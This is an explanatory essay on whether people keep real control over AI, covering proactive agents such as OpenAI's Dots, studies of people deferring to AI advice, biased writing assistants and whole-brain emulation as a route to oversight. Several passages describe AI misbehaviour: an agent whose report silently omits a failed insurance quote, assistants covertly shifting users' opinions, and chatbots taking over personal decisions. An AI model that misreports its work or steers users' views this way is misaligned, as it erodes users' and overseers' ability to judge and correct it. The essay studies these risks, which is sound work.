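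These results measure accuracy, not control. The hotel reviewers would have scored highest, at 73 percent, by accepting every answer the AI gave, but their role would then have been nominal. As AI improves, accepting its answers will be the most accurate policy for more tasks, and accuracy will become a weaker reason to let people overrule it. But unlike choosing a chess move or spotting a fake review, some decisions have answers that depend on who is asking. Whether a woman should move nearer to her parents depends partly on what she wants, so an AI can't simply outperform her as it would at chess.

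### Agents that start work unasked

In September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which the company's *Introducing dots* presents as "an extension of you". They can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported. Each has its own computer in the cloud, and at launch they ran on the GPT-6 Astra model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*.

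Unlike Yager's agents, a Dot can begin work without a request. Southern's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026) explains that between conversations it may review the apps its user has connected and run scheduled checks, but only with tools that can't change anything. Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026) relays OpenAI's story of an early tester whose Dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. The Dot prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives another example, in which a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

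Purchases through OpenAI's Wallet feature also need the user's approval, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026). Users decide which other actions a Dot may take on its own. They set these preferences through Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a Dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

The line between reading and acting is sensible because it keeps unrequested work reversible. The forgetful tester kept a real veto, and he could easily judge the invoice because he knew what work he had done. But a Dot that only reads can still influence its user through what it chooses to report. OpenAI also suggests using Dots to watch for apartments. Suppose a Dot looks through 400 listings and shows its user five. Choosing one apartment out of 400 takes about 8.6 bits, of which the user's choice among five supplies 2.3 and the filter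 supplies 6.3. If the user set the filter by specifying a maximum rent and a neighbourhood, they still made most of the decision, but if the Dot inferred their tastes from old emails, the Dot made most of it. The user could check the Dot's filtering by asking for ten random rejected listings and seeing whether they would have rejected them too.

An omission in an agent's report can also defeat an approval step that otherwise works. Suppose a man asks an agent to compare five insurance quotes, and one insurer's website won't load. The agent compares the other four and recommends the cheapest without mentioning the failure. The man has plenty of time to decide, and nothing happens without his consent. But he thinks he is approving the best of five offers, and the missing one might have been $200 cheaper. Asking him to confirm twice wouldn't help. He needs a record of which sites the agent opened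 and which ones failed, and ordinary software should produce it so that it doesn't depend on the agent's own summary.

### Deciding what to check

A lawyer might use a chatbot both to find counterexamples to her argument and to advise on whether her client should settle. When it finds a counterexample, it clearly extends her judgment. It may have saved her a week of searching, and she can read the case and decide whether it damages her argument, however the chatbot found it. When it recommends a settlement, its conclusion rests on estimates she may be unable to check and on priorities that are her client's to set.

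She can recover much of her control by asking for the parts of the recommendation separately. Suppose the other side offers $250,000. A trial would cost the client $30,000, and he would receive $500,000 if he won. The AI estimates his chance of winning at 60 percent, so on average a trial would leave him with

0.6 × $500,000 − $30,000 = $270,000,

and the AI recommends going to court. The two options are equal when the chance of winning is 56 percent. If the AI is too optimistic by just five percentage points, its advice is wrong even for a client who cares only about the average. The lawyer now knows that the decision turns on one number, and she can spend her time on that number, perhaps by asking a colleague who has tried similar cases and hasn't seen the AI's estimate.

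The client may care about more than the average outcome. If losing the case would mean losing his house, he might prefer to settle even with an 80 percent chance of winning. The AI's estimate could then be far too high or far too low without changing what he does, and the decision is his. He should tell the lawyer about the house before either of them reads the recommendation, because it is easier to say what matters to him before he has a recommendation to argue against.

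## What happens to people's judgment when they habitually follow AI advice?

Someone who usually follows an AI's advice on what to write, whom to date and how to vote has in practice merged with it, even with no hardware involved, unlike a client who consults it about one lawsuit and still runs the rest of his life. At first, the person who has merged this way seems to meet all four conditions for real control, since nothing happens without their consent and they can ignore the advice without penalty. Whether they keep meeting those conditions depends on how the habit changes them. Researchers have studied whether people accept wrong answers, lose skills, take on the advisor's opinions, or hand over decisions that depend on their own values.

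### Accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It contrasts this with offloading, in which a person hands over a defined piece of work, such as arithmetic, and stays in charge of the reasoning. The experiments used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

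In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time.

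That figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. The effect on accuracy is a better measure. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. With the AI available, accuracy rose to 71.0 percent when its answer was right and fell to 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and probably by more among those who asked for it. Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

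These people would have been a very weak check on the AI. They followed its right answers 92.7 percent of the time, not much more often than its wrong ones. If an AI is right half the time, learning that such a user accepted its answer raises the chance that the answer is right only to

0.927/(0.927 + 0.798) ≈ 54 percent.

The participants had some reason to trust ChatGPT, since it usually gets short puzzles right, and they had no reason to suspect sabotage. But in a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These people could see that the AI was often wrong, and they still followed 57.7 percent of the wrong advice they received. It is less clear how far the results apply to decisions that matter more to people than these puzzles did.

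People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking were more resistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found, across three experiments, that a low taste for effortful thinking was the trait most clearly related to being persuaded. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy.

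### Losing skill or losing attention

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared the same 19 doctors' unaided work before and after they had begun using AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, on days without it.

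The fall is unlikely to be chance, but AI may not be the only cause. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies. Busier doctors may search less thoroughly, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave similar warnings in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling beyond the Polish study.

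A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before, 26.7 percent with AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a small loss of skill but not with one as large as the Polish study found, although the two studies counted different growths.

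The timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This would make sense if the Polish doctors had become less attentive. They had 27 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from using the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

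Using AI before learning a skill can also reduce how much people learn. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Calculators and spreadsheets also saved time but did not cause a comparable loss, perhaps because students still had to work out the method.

Losing a skill doesn't always reduce control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person can still tell whether they have reached the right harbour. But a doctor who has stopped noticing adenomas can't tell when the AI misses one, so she can no longer judge the system she relies on.

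### Adopting the assistant's opinions

An AI can also change what people think without openly advising them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others used an editor in which GPT-3 suggested how to continue their text, much as email programs do. The researchers secretly set the assistant to argue for social media with one group of these writers and against it with the other.

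Participants could ignore the suggestions. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. Even so, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as people who wrote without an assistant. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of them said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted people's views the other way by a similar amount. Few participants noticed the influence, and only 10 percent of those who already agreed with the assistant recognised that its suggestions were one-sided.

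The researchers chose a strongly biased assistant and a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and they measured opinions only minutes later. A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, addressed some of these weaknesses. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported that 2,582 participants across two experiments wrote about more divisive questions, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Their opinions again moved towards the AI's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reported that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

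The suggestions may be more persuasive than a pamphlet because people feel they are expressing their own views. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A woman with mixed feelings about social media could agree with every favourable suggestion and never write down her doubts. She would sincerely agree with each suggestion she accepted, but the finished post would be more favourable than her original opinion, and she might then come to believe it. This weakens the fourth condition for real control, because the system has helped form the preferences she acts on.

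Friends and newspapers also shift people's opinions, but a single assistant can reach far more people than a friend can and push them all in the same direction. If a fifth of a country's voters wrote with such an assistant and moved 10 points, the national result would move two points, enough to decide a close referendum.

AI can also misrepresent people's opinions to others. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI. More than 11,000 readers, who did not know which were which, judged the writers to be more opinionated, competent and positive when the writers had used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even when the researchers pointed the distortions out.

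### Handing over personal decisions

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied how people use AI advice in real life by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used a privacy-preserving system in which AI models read and classified the text. They looked for conversations that might lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

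Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude wrote users' romantic messages in full over 50 to 100 exchanges and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next one. Users asked "what should I say", sent the answer with few or no changes and then asked for another.

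About 0.018 percent of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 270, contained evidence that someone had acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These people were well able to judge a message to their own partner and could have rewritten it, but they didn't use that control.

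The true numbers could be higher, because most people who regret a message probably don't go back and tell the chatbot. The classifications are also imprecise. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The study covered one company's product and treated each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone became less able to make decisions over time. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to an AI isn't harmful in itself.

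Users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were much lower when users had already acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. Because the approval comes before the regret, a company that trained its AI on immediate ratings could reward it for taking decisions away from people.

Officials consult chatbots too. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, for example to ask what others had done or whether the government should think the opposite. If he has already formed an opinion, such questions can improve his judgment by turning up objections he missed. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. This use is closer to Jakesch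 and colleagues' experiment, because the AI can make suggestions before the politician has settled on a view. In both cases, voters can't see how much of the decision or speech came from the politician they elected.

### Advice that is always right

All of this evidence concerns advisors that make mistakes or have biases. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined an advisor with neither problem in his short story "The Whispering Earring", published in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Alexander, 2012). In the story, a magical earring gives its wearer advice. Its first suggestion is always "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it.

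From then on, the earring's advice is always better than what the wearer would have decided alone. It has no goals of its own and recommends whatever will make the wearer happiest. At first it advises only on major decisions, but later it suggests what to eat for breakfast, and eventually it directs individual muscles. It does this in a language of hisses and clicks that the wearer comes to obey by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich, much loved and surrounded by family. A visiting sage learns that by the time wearers die, the parts of their brains used for thought have wasted away and the parts that handle reflexes have grown. He talks with the earring for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it away.

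The story assumes an advisor that is perfectly accurate and loyal, which no real advisor is. It also assumes that following advice all day destroys the brain, which the colonoscopy studies come nowhere near showing. But the story would work without the brain damage, because wearers with healthy brains who obeyed every click by reflex would be just as unable to decide anything.

Of the four conditions, the one that fails most completely is that the outcome depends on the person's choice. A new wearer who hears "become a soldier" thinks about it and agrees or refuses, but an experienced wearer's arm moves before there is any advice to consider. The wearer loses the power to refuse at the same time, because the earring can still come off but the wearer no longer makes the kind of decision that would lead to removing it. The fourth condition may still hold, since the earring serves the wearer's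 own goals and doesn't replace them.

One of the story's first readers wasn't sure she would care, and asked why it matters who is living a life if that life is successful and happy. Alexander asked in reply whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and then lived the same life, only better. Most people would refuse, but the comparison assumes that the earring's wearer is gone, which is the point in dispute. A comment on *sadly the whispering earring* argues that wearers still behave like their former selves but are more successful. A comment on *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* responds that something that achieves a person's goals better than they could isn't that person.

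The earring's first suggestion, that the wearer would be better off without it, is also a problem for the happy-life reply. If the earring is always right, this was true of every wearer, however well their life turned out. Some goals also lose their point when they are delegated. As another reader pointed out, someone who wants to solve a Sudoku puzzle gains nothing from being told where the numbers go. A person might feel the same about raising their children or deciding what they believe about God.

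A contented wearer no longer has control, even if they have lost nothing they care about. That may be acceptable with a magical earring whose loyalty the author guarantees. But people who propose merging with AI to keep it under human control need someone who would notice if the advice went bad, and after a few years the wearer would be the person least likely to notice.

### The case for deference

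The earring is an extreme case of a sensible policy. If an advisor is more accurate than the person it advises, overruling it will usually make things worse. Imagine a yes-or-no question on which the AI is right 95 percent of the time and a doctor 80 percent, with independent errors. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.95 × 0.20)/(0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 83 percent.

A doctor who always followed the AI would be right 95 percent of the time, while one who always trusted herself would be right 80 percent of the time. If she refuses to follow it because she values her independence, her patients suffer. Shaw and Nave agree that surrendering to a better system can be the best policy. Their results support this more strongly than the term "cognitive surrender" suggests. People with access to an AI that Shaw and Nave had set to be wrong about half the time still averaged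 about 51 percent correct, compared with 46 percent for people working alone.

So a person who decides well should often defer. But the argument depends on the 95 percent figure, which has to come from a source other than the AI. The figure also has to apply to the question at hand, since an AI that reads X-rays well may be poor at judging whether a frail patient should have surgery. And "right" has to mean right by the user's own standards. A shopping assistant could predict with 95 percent accuracy which products its owner will buy, which is useful to the shop, without being as good at predicting which ones he will be glad he bought.

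People who defer completely stop producing this evidence. If a doctor accepts everything the AI recommends, their rate of agreement is 100 percent whether the AI is excellent or terrible. Suppose an update cuts the AI's accuracy from 95 to 85 percent. A doctor who independently checks 20 cases over the next month has about a 4 percent chance of seeing no errors (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04), compared with 72 percent for a doctor who checks two (0.85² ≈ 0.72).

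Users could rely on auditors instead of all checking the AI themselves. But each user then has a reason to leave the checking to others, and if everyone does, the AI's good reputation will be based on tests of an older version.

Reliance on AI can also distort the evidence that people do collect about it. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before they had any AI. Once they had it, they found them in 25.3 percent on days with AI and 22.4 percent on days without it. Comparing only the last two figures would make the AI seem to help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in earlier randomised trials may come from a decline in the performance of the unaided doctors used for comparison. Their own study is too weak to establish this, but anyone who tests an AI against people who already depend on it could overestimate its benefit in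 the same way. Similarly, if an assistant gradually moves its users towards the views it expresses, they will agree with it more often and may conclude that its judgment has improved.

### What helps people keep judging

The most encouraging remedy so far is the combination of pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
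| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice after asking for it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice after asking for it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

The motivated group rejected twice as much wrong advice as the other group and followed slightly more right advice, so they became more discerning and not just more suspicious. But wrong advice hurt them more, putting them 19 percentage points below what they could do alone, compared with 12 for the other group. By these figures, an AI has to be right about 53 percent of the time before access to it helps the motivated group, compared with about 31 percent for the other group, because people who do better alone need a more accurate advisor.

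The experiment didn't separate the effects of money and feedback, and feedback is harder to provide outside a laboratory, where there may be no answer key. Someone who takes an AI's advice to leave a job, for example, may never find out whether staying would have been better. Time matters too. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle cut the accuracy of people without AI from 47 to 33 percent. Under the same limit, frequent users of the AI got 71 percent right when it was right and only 12 percent when it was wrong. An employer who introduces AI and then shortens the schedule to match takes away the time people need to catch its mistakes.

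Asking people to decide before they see the advice is a common proposal, but it can make them less accurate if the AI is good. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help, and some had to record their own findings first. Those who did agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor who becomes 10 percent more likely to reject any recommendation will reject about nine more correct recommendations for each extra wrong one.

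Recording an answer first didn't make the radiologists slower, probably because they had to look at the X-ray anyway. Answering first adds much more time when the AI would otherwise do the work from scratch. If a report takes an hour to write and five minutes to review, a person who writes it first loses the 55 minutes the AI would have saved. Doing this for one report in ten would add an average of five and a half minutes per report and still give the writer regular practice and an independent version to compare with the AI's.

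Changing the AI is another option. Röttger and colleagues trained models to reward writing suggestions that distorted the user's views less. The distortions decreased, but users accepted fewer of the suggestions. A company that competes on user satisfaction might therefore be reluctant to make the change, even though its users had objected to the distortions.

One of Alexander's readers proposed wearing the earring for only a day or two a week, and taking it off for a month if it ever told him to do something for which he could see no plausible reason. This would keep him in practice and make him ask for reasons while he could still understand them. The Polish doctors followed a similar schedule by accident, since they regularly worked without AI, but their unaided detection rate still fell. The days without AI may not have preserved their skill, but they revealed a decline that would otherwise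 have gone unnoticed.

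## Would an uploaded human mind keep human control?

Whole-brain emulation would move a person's thinking onto a computer, which might run it much faster than a biological brain can. Brain implants, headsets and chatbots leave their users thinking at biological speed. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) writes that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". If emulation worked, it would be the strongest form of merger, because the entire faster mind would be human.

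### From a brain to a program

The standard plan comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that followed a workshop in Oxford. With today's methods, the steps would be roughly these:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice under a microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. **Map.** Software lines up the images, traces each neuron through them and finds the synapses, the points where neurons connect. People correct its mistakes.
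3. **Model the cells.** Researchers work out how each type of neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience.
4. **Simulate.** A computer calculates the state of every neuron again and again, in very short steps.
5. **Add a body and a world.** Other software supplies sights and sounds, and turns the brain's output into speech and movement.

Sandberg and Bostrom think people could upload a human mind without understanding how a brain produces intelligence. People would need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes. A printer can similarly reproduce a book in a language he can't read.

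The copy has to match the original on the inside. If x(t) is the brain's state at time t, then its next state follows from a rule f:

x(t + 1) = f(input, x(t)).

A simulation only has to produce the same behaviour as the brain, while an emulation has to follow the same rule as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention. An emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't. This matters for control because people most need an overseer's judgment in situations that a diary wouldn't cover.

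### Flies, fish, mice and people

Nobody has faithfully emulated any animal, not even a worm with 302 neurons whose wiring biologists mapped almost forty years ago. The table shows how far each part of the work had come when Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed it in 2025.

| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded together in a living animal | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | About half | Reproduce basic movements |
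| Fruit fly | Complete | Tens of thousands | Predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged; checking under way | About 80 percent of the brain | Reproduce some eye and swimming responses |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain | About a million, in the cortex | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small areas, in patients | Huge networks of simplified neurons that copy no particular person |

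A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that scanning a whole brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and $4 billion. Checking the map by hand at the rate reviewers managed for that cubic millimetre would take 300 billion hours, though AI is quickly reducing this work.

The most visible progress in 2026 was on flies. In March the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported. The model, which controlled a virtual body, had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more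 cautious and called the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, then showed that a lifelike video proves little. They connected a worm's wiring map to a fly's virtual body, and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and nobody learned anything about either animal from the model.

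In September, Google publicised a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, containing over 166,000 neurons (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *See a map of the male fruit fly brain*). Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that programmers immediately had it playing the video game Doom. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined such demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In one popular example, the fly had learned a single track of a music game and made little use of what it saw.

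A wiring map records which neurons connect and by how many synapses. Mineault explains that it leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it and how each cell behaves electrically. The simplest fly model gives every neuron the same properties and multiplies every connection by one constant, chosen by trial and error. This works surprisingly well for simple reflexes, but few people would trust it to reproduce a personality.

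Two projects on *Danionella*, a tiny fish, may help fill these gaps. Bahramani (2026), in *A 2.5 µm adult Danionella cerebrum atlas joins BrainGlobe*, explains that no bone forms over the fish's brain, so researchers can watch individual cells in a living adult. Another team mapped gene activity throughout the fish's body, according to Life Science Network's *Scientists create the first whole-body single-cell atlas of an adult vertebrate*. Gene activity helps identify each neuron's type, which its shape alone may not reveal.

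### Years in a day

The case for emulation as a safety measure starts with the fact that human minds are familiar to us. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs". A faithful copy of a careful, decent person would have that person's conscience and doubts. Its preferences would come from a human life, as the fourth condition for real control requires.

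It could also be fast. At 1,000 times human speed, one day would give it

1 day × 1,000 = 1,000 days ≈ 2.7 years

of its own time. The limit of about 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister found would still apply to its thinking, but to each second as the emulation experienced it, so by an outside clock the rate would be 10,000. An ordinary supervisor of 100 AI agents could read one in every 1,800 tokens they wrote. An emulation at this speed could read more than half of them, and two emulations could read them all. Salamon points out that the United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building an atomic bomb. A project with a lead like that could give its emulated researchers 4,000 years to work on safety.

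The same difference in speed would put the people outside at a disadvantage. If a supervisor took a minute to answer a question, the emulation would wait almost 17 hours. While she slept for eight hours, it would live through 11 months. If it wrote only 300 words per hour of its own time, it would produce 300,000 per hour of hers, and she could read about 5 percent of them. Supervising the emulation would be much like supervising a fast AI system.

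Hardware makes such speeds unlikely for the first emulations. At human speed, a simulated brain has to update every tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must exchange results before the next update. At 1,000 times human speed, each update would have to finish in a ten-millionth of a second. Light travels 30 metres in that time, and a message between networked computers takes about ten times as long. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts one to five times human speed, using about 20,000 leading AI chips and costing $40,000 an hour. The largest brain-sized simulation so far, with much simpler neurons, ran about 120 times slower than real life.

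People could supervise an emulation that ran at five times their own speed, but it could read only one in every 360 tokens the agents produced. An emulation fast enough to keep up with the agents would be too fast for people to follow. People would have to trust it, so human control would depend heavily on how faithfully it copied the original mind.

### A slightly wrong copy

Most current brain models keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they can't learn. A copy of a person made this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it could hardly oversee a long project.

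To learn as the original person did, the emulation needs accurate rules for how synapses change over hours and days. Scientists know these rules much less well than the rules for fast electrical signals, and current high-resolution methods destroy the tissue, so nobody can use them to examine the same synapses twice. The LessWrong essay argues that small errors in these rules could have large effects, since antidepressants, lack of sleep and minor genetic differences all alter how people think and feel. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might think and feel as the original person would after years on a drug.

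Doctors could reduce the manic Dutch patient's stimulation to find out what he wanted without it. An emulation with a faulty learning rule could not be checked this way, because the fault would be in the program that does all of its thinking.

Builders might use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical copy that is "just like a human on the scale of 30 seconds" but slowly diverges because its learning algorithms aren't human. It is easier to train software to be useful than to train it to generalise as a human would. The more of the mind that comes from such training, the weaker the claim that the way it was built guarantees human values.

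Lifelike behaviour would be poor evidence of a good copy, as the walking worm showed. For a better test, the volunteer could decide several hundred hard cases before the scan, decide them again a month later, and leave both sets of answers with someone independent. If she agreed with herself 85 percent of the time, a good copy should agree with her about as often. This would test the copy's starting point but not its later development. At 1,000 times human speed, the copy would live ten years in less than four days, but nobody could say how the volunteer would have changed over ten years.

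Supporters can reply that even an imperfect emulation is safer than an unfamiliar AI. Salamon argues that possible minds could have a much wider range of values than animals do, let alone people. An emulation that had become moodier or more impulsive would still understand pain and promises in a human way. The LessWrong essay questions whether this makes it more trustworthy. Developers can inspect the internal states of language models far more easily than those of an emulation. They have also put great effort into training and testing these models, while nobody has seen how a person behaves as a program.

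The supporters' reply seems good for small errors in an otherwise complete copy, but weak for a copy that is half machine learning. Even a perfect copy, if run at 1,000 times human speed, would live for a thousand years in each calendar year, and no human ruler has had to stay decent for that long. One remedy would be to retire each emulation after a few years of its own time and start again from the original scan, but this would give considerable power to whoever keeps the scan.

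### Who runs the computer

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes what a computer's operator could do to an emulation running on it. The operator could save the emulation at its most productive moment, make a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. The operator could also test copies' loyalty in staged situations, or alter the program to imitate drugs or brain surgery, try this on thousands of copies, and keep the ones the operator preferred.

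A host could obtain consent without altering the mind at all. Suppose a cautious emulation would approve a certain plan in only 1 percent of runs, depending on its mood and on how someone presented the plan. If the host restarts it from the same saved morning 500 times, the chance of at least one approval is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent.

The host can then delete the 499 or so other runs and publish a sincere approval from a mind that nobody lied to. The emulation had its own preferences and could judge the plan, but its choice did not determine the outcome, because the host chose which of its choices to keep. Unlike a prisoner who refuses to sign, a restarted emulation doesn't remember having refused.

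Shulman also sees good uses for these powers. Copies of one trusted person could enforce a liberal constitution, and frequent resets would stop their views from drifting. Two countries that distrusted each other could send joint teams of emulated inspectors into each other's territory, then reset them so they couldn't pass on military secrets. But he warns that a tyrant could use the same methods to staff the army, police and bureaucracy with copies that never waver, and so make the tyranny permanent.

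Legal protection is the natural answer. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposed judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. If lawmakers extended the analogy to people, an emulation would have the same rights as the person it was copied from, and copying, editing or deleting it without consent would be a serious crime. Lawmakers could also require several independent bodies to hold records of every start and reset, which would expose the 500 attempts.

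Such rights would depend on how secure the computers were. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if that time were easy to steal. A thief could also steal a file containing an entire person, and might run it where no court could find it. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open development, but think openness could make things worse if computers can't be made secure.

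Full legal freedom would create the opposite problem, since an emulation that controlled its own hardware and ran 1,000 times faster than everyone else would be accountable to nobody. The best compromise is probably to treat pausing differently from editing and copying. Pausing an emulation doesn't change its memory or character, so a court could be allowed to order a pause quickly. Editing or copying it would require its consent and a public record. The pause should also last for the whole hearing, because an emulation left running at that speed would experience a 30-day case as an 82-year wait.

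### Selecting for obedience

The choice of whom to copy could weaken human control even if no host mistreated any emulation. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which a firm trains one emulation (an "em") for a job and copies it a million times. He expects competition between copies to push their wages close to the cost of running them. Most ems in the book are temporary copies that end after a short task. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects the whole em population to come from perhaps a few hundred to a thousand people, most of them exceptionally productive.

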